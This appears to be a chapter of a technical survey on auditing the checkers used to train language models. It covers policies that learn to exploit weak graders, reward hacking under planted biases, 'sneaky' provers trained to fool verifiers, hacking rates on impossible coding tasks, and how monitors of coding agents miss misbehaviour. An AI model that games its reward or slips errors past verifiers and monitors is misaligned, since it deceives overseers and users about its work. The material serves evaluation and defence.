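A verifier may be stronger because it has more time than Wen and colleagues' hurried readers had, or because it has tools that let it run a program or look up a source. A reference answer can matter even more, and the grader that exposed the wrong Olympiad proofs had one. Expertise helps where the evidence is hard to interpret, as with research-level proofs.

A model from a different family isn't necessarily more accurate, but it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the checker.

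A *gold standard* is a verdict that the developer can treat as the truth. A simple calculation provides one for Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, and a full set of tests nearly does so for a short program. Medical advice has no gold standard because doctors disagree, so the developer may have to settle for a verifier that is only more accurate than the checker. The developer then has to show that it is more accurate by comparing both with careful human verdicts. This comparison works best on the trained policy's own answers, because those are where the checker is most likely to have become less accurate.

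### A panel of judges for rubric-graded answers

Mahmoud and colleagues audited rubric-graded answers in this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. An error is a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and a miss is an error that the checker credits as met.

In each subject, the researchers trained one policy with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The held-out verifier was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, each policy's checker and the panel graded its answers to the same 300 test prompts.

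To measure how much of the improvement was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at *newly credited* criteria, meaning those that the checker credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the one before. Their *exploitation rate* is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

where the weights are those that the rubric assigns to its criteria. Suppose the checker newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. The judges all reject four, all accept four and disagree about two. The exploitation rate is 40%, although a majority of the panel might have rejected six.

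Mahmoud and colleagues describe the measure as a lower bound on the share of new credits that are wrong, because it doesn't count a credit as wrong when the judges disagree. The bound holds only if the panel is right when it is unanimous. If all three judges reject a criterion that the answer does meet, the rate comes out too high.

| Training checker | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
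|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend matters more than the level, because a checker that makes mistakes will credit some unmet criteria even if training does nothing to encourage this. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments were wrong credits and 6.8% were wrong rejections, taking the panel's majority vote as correct. The untrained model met about 29% of the criteria by weight, so GPT-4o-mini credited about 33% of them (29 − 6.8 + 10.3). By this rough estimate from the published figures, about three in ten of its credits were wrong before training began.

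The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 16%, so ordinary mistakes alone would produce roughly its exploitation rate of 15–21%, without any evasion. GPT-4o-mini's rate started somewhat above its estimated baseline and ended at about twice it, which ordinary mistakes can't explain.

Chance also affects the measure. A policy's answers vary, so a criterion can count as newly credited just because the latest answer mentioned something the previous one left out. Borderline criteria probably switch back and forth most often, and the checker is also most likely to be wrong about them.

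Training with the weak checker removed errors, at least at first. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.353 by step 200 and then levelled off. The weak checker's own score was still at or near its highest point when training ended, so a developer with only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

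The exploitation rate doesn't seem to rise only in small policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. But they ran each setting only once, so the effect of random variation between training runs is unknown.

### Checking the panel

To check whether the panel was tracking real quality, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a checker nor a panel member, graded the answers. The policy trained with the weak checker improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong checker reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score. By these figures, the first policy lost about a fifth of its gain,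 although Mahmoud and colleagues describe the loss as a quarter in the text.

A second test compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or unmet. The test measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the experts' verdicts of that kind that it matches.

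| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak checker) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong checker) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on comparable benchmarks. It agrees with them clearly more than the weak checker does, which supports the main finding, but hardly more than the strong checker does. When the panel rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited, either could therefore have been wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger checker reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but the evidence that some exploitation remains is much weaker than the evidence that it is reduced.

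Also, the experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies. The comparison therefore shows that the panel grades competently in general, but not that it still did so on the trained policies' answers.

### How the checkers went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by type. In 36.0% of cases, the checker credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, for example by listing two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a loose match. For instance, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a loose match might say only that pregnancy affects the blood.

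The weak checker gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies produced more of the near misses that language models already tend to accept, and apparently didn't need to find an unusual loophole. This suggests that a developer could find the checker's likely weak points by studying its mistakes before training.

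### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It relies on a policy doing much better when its prompt includes the rubric. The panel scored the untrained medical model at 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Answers written with the rubric can therefore serve as a target for the answers the policy writes without it.

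At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The developer then computes how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

Mahmoud and colleagues call this the *self-internalization gap*. It is normally negative because the answers look less likely without the rubric, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted.

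In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak checkers, the gap stopped closing partway through training, even though the training reward kept rising. The gap always reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's best score.

In the three medical runs with the weak checker, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training reward was highest. The gap is easy to compute and worth tracking, although training too long did little damage by the panel's measure. It can show that the policy has stopped getting closer to what the rubric describes, but not how many errors the checker missed.

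### Errors the rubric never asks about

The panel and the checker used the same rubrics, so both could miss a false statement that no criterion covered. To look for such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical run with the strong checker, where the earlier audit had found little wrong.

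Three judge models compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. Both comparisons had a clear winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. Of these, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 373 with the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 355 without it. On 304 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

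| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As with the rubric-trained model in Ryu and colleagues' study, one would expect this from a reward that mostly checks whether things are present. Answers met 42.5% of the criteria that check whether something is present, up from 27.6%, but the share they met of criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

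The drop in factual correctness doesn't mean that a larger share of claims was wrong. The judges' instructions based that rating on the *number* of false claims, with the lowest mark for five or more, so a longer answer would score worse even at the same error rate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly varied with the rubric score. Readers of the longer answers still encounter more false claims.

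The judges also had instructions to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. This preference is reasonable, but it makes the reversal less surprising, and judges with different instructions might have rated the trained model higher. On HealthBench prompts, where the rubrics put more weight on things to avoid, the untrained model's advantage was much smaller, at 0.24 points overall.

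The audit with the rubric measures the checker's recall and false-alarm rate on the criteria, but gives no information about the error rate among claims the rubric leaves out. A better checker can't fix that, although it did help in other ways. In the comparison across runs, the overall rating fell 0.95 points with the strong medical checker and 2.26 with the weak one. A developer who uses rubrics therefore needs both a held-out verifier that applies the same criteria more accurately than the checker and one that checks for different things.

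### Testing the audit with planted biases

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows when the policy began to exploit the checker, so it is hard to say whether an audit caught it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed in which they controlled the checker's bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second looked for a planted feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer's own quality. The training reward was

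rubric score + 0.5·b

where b is 1 if the second judge found the feature and 0 if it didn't. The gap between the training reward and the rubric score is thus always half the share of answers that contain the feature.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted preferences on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical advice). They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. To avoid depending on one pair of thresholds, they tried twelve and took the most common result.

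In two of the eight runs the policy never exploited the bias. The table shows the other six. The final scores are for IFBench, a test of instruction following, and HealthBench. Without a planted bias, training raised the IFBench score from the untrained model's 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4.

| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Final score |
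|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Hacking generally began later when the ratio was lower, probably because reinforcing successful answers didn't also reinforce the feature. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that trigger phrases spread more easily if they tend to appear in correct answers.

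The late starts are the most useful result for planning an audit. An audit that ended at step 400 would have found nothing wrong with either self-praise run, though these two runs ended with the lowest scores on their benchmarks. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common in the 100 steps after hacking began, so widely spaced checkpoints could miss most of the change.

The testbed is cleaner than a real training run because the bias is known. It still shares a limitation with real audits, because the rubric score comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and any weakness in that model raises both the training reward and the "clean" score.

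Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could identify when hacking began without seeing the clean score. The agent received only the prompts, answers, rubrics and training reward, and could compare answers from different stages of training. Its best version was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps off in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent's results are consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, since the agent read the answers as well as the verdicts. But a plausible wrong date in an answer would be much harder to notice by comparing early and late answers than a sudden habit of self-praise.

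### What developers publish

Developers report falling error rates in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but the share of its responses with at least one error was only 3% lower. OpenAI attributes the difference to the newer model making more claims per response.

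Extra claims per response can offset most of a drop in the error rate per claim. Suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response, 5% of them wrong, and that the 23% is a cut in that error rate. If errors are independent, 64% of the older model's responses contain at least one. For that share to fall by only 3%, the newer model would need to make about 25 claims per response, and it would then make about 0.96 errors per response instead of 1. Because OpenAI published both rates, a reader can see that the share of responses with an error fell much less than the error rate per claim.

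Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported larger reductions. The journalist Peters writes in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the company reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and a 37.3% reduction on conversations flagged for factual errors.

A language model with web access did the grading. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't give the grader's recall, compare its verdicts with human ones, or say whether a similar grader supplied reward during training. The section on bias does report that the model grading stereotypes had given ratings consistent with people's.

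Missed errors alone could explain the 52.5% reduction only if the grader's recall on the new model's errors were less than half its recall on the old model's. That is a large drop, but Zhou and colleagues saw a larger one between two solvers, though neither had been trained against the verifier. Web access probably makes such a drop less likely. A few hundred human verdicts on each model's claims would be far better evidence than a guess about the grader.

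The choice of prompts can also make a new model look more accurate than it is. If users flagged a conversation because an earlier model made a mistake in it, a newer model with different weaknesses will tend to do better there, even if it makes as many mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) partly separates this effect from a general improvement. It reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated those specific errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall.

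Tests with known answers provide an outside check. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* describes results from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-5.5 therefore rarely declines when it doesn't know the answer. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, which count wrong claims in ordinary responses.

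OpenAI has also begun to correct for padding. In its 2026 cards, it subtracts points from HealthBench scores for responses longer than 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. It estimated the size of the correction by running its models at different levels of verbosity. Before the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2, slightly above GPT-5's 63.1, but its responses were about 45% longer. After the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

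For reward hacking, developers can avoid part of the problem by setting tasks with no honest solution, so that any apparent success is suspect. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Such figures can still be wrong for ordinary reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the results it had published for an evaluation of this type in the Claude Opus 4 system card.

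The GPT-5.5 card has a better example of validation, though for a different kind of checker. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for misbehaviour by its coding agents and rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, the monitor's recall was 97.6%. On 63 borderline cases, it was 69%.

To test how well the monitor would catch unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of each kind from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at 3, the level at which humans usually review a case.

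## When the stronger verifier misses the same errors

If a checker and a held-out verifier miss the same errors, both can find fewer errors even when the policy doesn't make fewer. They miss some of the same errors before any training. Training can increase the number they both miss, and so can a developer who uses the audit's results to decide what to train next.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

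*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. One judge was Perplexity's Decider, which returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. The others were three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four rated essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

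Rao and Callison-Burch took the Decider's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 items in all, and checked the language models' verdicts on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the Decider's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected number was 120.7, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The same test on the most confident errors of Jev, another model of the Decider's type, found 242 repeats out of 252.

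Stronger verifiers did only slightly better. Three more expensive models from the same vendors repeated 201 of the Decider's 252 errors, although two of them were older than the cheap models they replaced.

The overlap is smaller across all of the Decider's errors than among its most confident ones. The language models repeated 45% to 65% of all its errors, depending on the dataset, which was 2 to 22 percentage points more than expected. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In the six datasets with several human raters per item, the raters had disagreed about 67 of the 72 sampled errors.

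HealthBench provides a cleaner test because the physicians were unanimous on all 12 errors sampled from it. The language models repeated 16 of 36 verdicts there, a smaller overlap but still nearly twice the 8.9 expected under independence.

A verifier that doesn't repeat an error hasn't necessarily caught it. On the essays, the language models gave the same verdict as the Decider in only 16 of 36 cases, slightly fewer than expected. But all 36 of their verdicts were wrong, and the 20 that differed were even further below the human rating than the Decider's.

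### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would give as much information as the panel.

To compute it, one needs items with known answers. For each judge, write 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. Then calculate the correlation between each pair of judges' lists, and average over all pairs to get φ. For k judges, the effective number of votes is

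n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of k judges' errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)·φ)/k, while the average of n independent judges' errors has variance v/n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula. With no correlation (φ = 0), n equals k, and with perfect correlation (φ = 1), n equals 1.

Kohli had nine frontier models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

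9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation, φ, would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

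Ambiguous items explain only part of this. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. At Kohli's average correlation, a panel of three like the one in Mahmoud and colleagues' audit would be worth about 1.7 votes, but this is only a rough guide because the tasks are so different.

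*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss in another panel, where ten open-weight judges amounted to 3.5 effective votes. It also reports that the errors of two trained judges that differed only in their random seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A retrained copy of the checker is therefore a poor choice of held-out verifier.

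However, the effective number of votes measures how redundant the judges are, not how accurate they are. On a benchmark of paired responses, Kohli's nine judges provided only 2.0 effective votes, but their majority was right 92.7% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

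An audit can also use a verifier whose errors partly overlap with the checker's, as long as it catches a reasonable share of what the checker misses. Even judges with a correlation of 0.4 often disagree. But when judges share blind spots, their agreement is weak evidence that a particular claim is right. Shared blind spots also distort estimates that use the overlap between checkers to infer how many errors went undetected, which a later section covers.

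### When evasion carries over to the verifier

So far we have treated the overlap between the errors the two judges miss as a fixed property of the judges. Training can increase its effect, because a policy that learns to make errors the checker misses may also learn to make errors the verifier misses.

Suppose a policy makes 200 errors, of which the checker misses 40 and the verifier misses 20. Of the 40 errors the checker misses, the verifier also misses 4 if the misses are independent and 20 if they overlap as much as possible. Now suppose training removes no errors but turns all of them into the kind the checker misses.

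| | True errors | Found by the checker | Found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 160 | 180 |
| After, independent misses | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| After, maximum overlap | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| After, only errors that both miss | 200 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the verifier finds 44% fewer errors, so both judges' results show an improvement that didn't happen. But a developer who compares their verdicts claim by claim would still see the evasion, because the checker missed 20 of the 180 errors that the verifier found before training and now misses all 100. In the last row, further training has left only errors that neither judge can catch, so the audit would show nothing wrong.

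According to Gupta and Joshi, outputs optimised against one judge have also misled the judge held out as gold.

Errors that get past the training checker don't always get past the stronger verifier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak checker, the held-out score stalled or fell while the training score stayed high, which couldn't have happened if the verifier had accepted everything the checker did. These cases may give too hopeful a picture, though, because an audit can't reveal evasion when the verifier misses all the same errors as the checker, and such a run would look like a success.

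A developer can measure the transfer directly by training a policy against the checker on tasks with known answers, then testing the verifier's recall on the policy's errors. If the verifier's recall has fallen too, there is less reason to trust its verdicts on other tasks. The test can't rule out transfer on tasks where nobody knows the answers, which are usually the tasks a verifier is needed for.

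### Validating against a verifier and training against it

Developers can act on a held-out verifier's verdicts without adding them to the reward, for example by choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is different from training on the verifier slowly. The post is about tests for models with unintended goals, but the argument applies equally to tests for hidden errors.

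Suppose half of all training runs are good, meaning that they remove errors, and half are bad, meaning that they mostly hide them. Of the good runs, 90% pass the audit, and of the bad runs, 30% do. The probability that a passing run is good is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If a run fails, the developer discards it and starts another in the same way. The run that eventually passes is still 75% likely to be good, because discarding failed runs doesn't make a bad run more likely to pass.

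If the developer instead adds the verifier's verdict to the reward, training can turn a bad run that fails into a bad run that passes. The post assumes that this takes only a small change to the model. If the pass rate of bad runs rises to 90%, the calculation becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

A pass now gives no information about whether a run is good, since half of all runs were good to begin with. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works on strangers who didn't expect it, but not if a poster has advertised the sentence along with a prize.

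*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects that training on a test can also produce more good runs. It writes the calculation in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = (pass rate of good runs / pass rate of bad runs) × odds before the audit

In the example, validation gives 3 × 1, or odds of three to one, and training on the verifier gives 1 × 1, or even odds. But if adding the verifier to the reward also raised the share of good runs from 50% to 80%, a passing run would be 80% likely to be good, which is higher than the 75% from validation. The developer would probably have a better model but could no longer use the verifier to check it. This can be sensible if the developer has another way to measure errors.

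Validation also helps little when good runs are rare. The original post concedes that if 1% of runs are good and good runs are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing run has only about a 2% chance of being good.

### Repeated selection on audit results

In practice, developers usually look at the audit, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. The original post acknowledges that this is no longer random sampling, because earlier scores guide later attempts, but says it is plausibly much closer to random sampling than to training on the verifier.

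The amount of information involved supports that view, because choosing one of 16 checkpoints passes at most four bits from the verifier to the final model, whereas a reward uses a verdict on every output. But the information adds up over many rounds, and detailed feedback carries more of it than a single score. A developer who reads the failed outputs and writes new training examples to fix them is moving towards training on the verifier.

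In the example, the effect depends on how far this raises the pass rate of bad runs.

| Pass rate of bad runs | Chance that a passing run is good |
|---|---|
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% |

A developer can't learn from the audit how often bad runs pass it. If more runs pass after a change to the training recipe, the change may have produced more good runs or helped bad ones pass. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes the related point that iterating against a detector, or even training against it, is more useful when the detector is more robust.

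Repeated selection can mislead even if bad runs never get better at passing. As noted in the reply, separate runs share a recipe and the people who designed it, so earlier failures are evidence about later runs. Suppose there is an equal chance that the recipe produces 80% good runs or only 20%. A run that passes on the first attempt is 75% likely to be good, as before. If three runs fail and the fourth passes, the recipe is probably the worse one, and the fourth run is only 47% likely to be good. A developer who reports only the pass therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

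Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured error rate also makes that rate likely to be an underestimate. Suppose 20 checkpoints each get 20% of answers wrong, and the verifier grades 300 answers from each. If the sampling noise is independent across checkpoints, the best-looking one will appear to get only about 16% wrong. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts corrects for this. It doesn't correct for selecting a checkpoint because the verifier misses its errors, since the same verifier will miss the same kinds of errors again.

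### Evidence of a different kind

The Decider and the language models had different designs, but they all judged an answer by reading it. Running a program, finding a source or checking a formal proof brings in information that isn't in the answer, so the verdict depends less on how the answer is written, though each of these methods also misses some kinds of errors.

Running code reveals only the failures that the tests trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that giving HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9%. But when language models wrote tests to close gaps in another benchmark, the tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the known correct solution.

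The formal statement in a proof may not match the original problem. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. About 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks found thousands of apparent defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

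Retrieval works for claims that someone has written about, but fails for the obscure or vague claims discussed earlier. It is also less independent than it seems if a language model decides whether the source supports the claim, since that model may accept claims as easily as the checker does.

Experts without a time limit can do all of these things and also notice errors that nobody thought to test for. People's errors also seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models, although the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable. But experts are expensive, so they can judge only a small sample, and they make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions.

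### Retraining the verifier on current errors

A fixed verifier may become worse at catching the policy's errors as those errors change. In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier learns from them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

In each round, a small verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds. Then the prover, a larger model that writes the solutions, trains against that verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that do. The next verifier's training data includes these wrong solutions.

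Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of it remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

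The game also made contractors working under time limits more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The drop in accuracy comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests that errors selected to fool a small model can also be harder for people to spot.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the prover became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution then judged them less accurately. So solutions can become harder to check even when the reward is accurate and doesn't reward hiding errors. The prover-verifier game kept solutions readable, but its helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness.

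The main limitation for auditing is that retraining the verifier requires labels showing which solutions are wrong. If those labels come from another judge, the retrained verifier will learn to miss the errors that judge misses. Kirchner and colleagues also describe their attacks as far from complete. In their experiment, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar limit in another experiment. Retraining a judge on inputs that fooled it cut its misses during training from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it about 9% to 31% of the time.

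Retraining the verifier also makes error counts from different dates incomparable. If the verifier finds more errors this month, either the policy or the verifier may have changed. A developer can make the counts comparable by saving the policy's earlier answers and regrading them with the latest verifier.

### An audit reserved for a single use

The simplest protection against repeated selection is to keep one verifier and one set of prompts unused until the end. The developer can consult a second verifier as often as necessary during training, then use the reserved one once, on the final model. Its verdict hasn't influenced any choice of data, reward or checkpoint, so the developer can't have kept a bad run because this verifier missed its errors.

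The reserved audit adds less if the two verifiers miss the same errors. With the pass rates from the first example, a run that passes two independent audits is 90% likely to be good. If the audits always give the same verdict, the figure stays at 75%, as it was after one audit. Two language models reading the same answers would probably fall somewhere between these cases, so a reserved audit adds more if it runs code, checks sources or consults experts.

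A reserved audit also loses its independence once the developer uses its results to fix the model. The next version then needs new prompts and preferably a new verifier. Few developers will have many good verifiers to spare, and if a model fails its only independent test, there may be strong pressure to make one more round of changes and release it.

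## Estimating undetected errors by sampling outputs that passed

Experts can't grade every output of a model in training, but a few hundred of their judgments can give a rough estimate of how many errors the checker missed, provided some are of outputs that passed. Reviewing only flagged outputs shows how many flags are false alarms, but not how many errors were missed. The same problem arises in medicine. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that doctors usually give the confirming test only to people whose first test was positive.

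Accurate flags can also create false confidence about the outputs that weren't flagged. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a database for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, but they had found only 20% of the relevant documents on average.

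### From a sample to a count

The most direct way to estimate undetected errors is to draw a random sample of the outputs that the checker passed, have the best available verifier judge the sample, and multiply the share it judges wrong by the total number of outputs that passed.

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs at each checkpoint and the checker raises no false alarms. An auditor judges 300 passed outputs from each checkpoint.

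| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Passed | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Wrong among the 300 sampled | 9 | 12 |
| Error rate among passed outputs | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Estimated hidden errors | 270 | 384 |
| Undetected-error rate | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Estimated true errors | 1,270 | 784 |
| Estimated recall | 79% | 51% |

Flags fell by 60%, but the estimated number of true errors fell by only 38%, and hidden errors seem to have risen. If the checker raised false alarms, the auditor would also need to judge a sample of flagged outputs to estimate how many were wrong.

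The table has two rates that are easy to confuse. The error rate among passed outputs, v, is the risk for someone who sees only what the checker let through. The undetected-error rate, u, is the number of those same errors divided by all 10,000 outputs. The two are close here because the checker passes nearly everything, but they can move in opposite directions. If a checker flags 5,000 of 10,000 outputs and misses 250 errors, v is 5% and u is 2.5%. If it later flags 1,000 and misses 360, v falls to 4% but u rises to 3.6%. The undetected-error rate is safer for comparing checkpoints because its denominator doesn't depend on how many outputs the checker flags.

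In symbols, the formula for v from Gulati and Wunder mentioned earlier, the residual-risk identity, is

v = t(1 − s)/(1 − m)

Here t is the true error rate, s is the recall and m is the measured error rate, assuming every output can be checked. Before training, the formula gives v = 12.7% × 21.3% / 90%, or 3.0%. Epidemiologists know v as one minus the negative predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives an equivalent formula.

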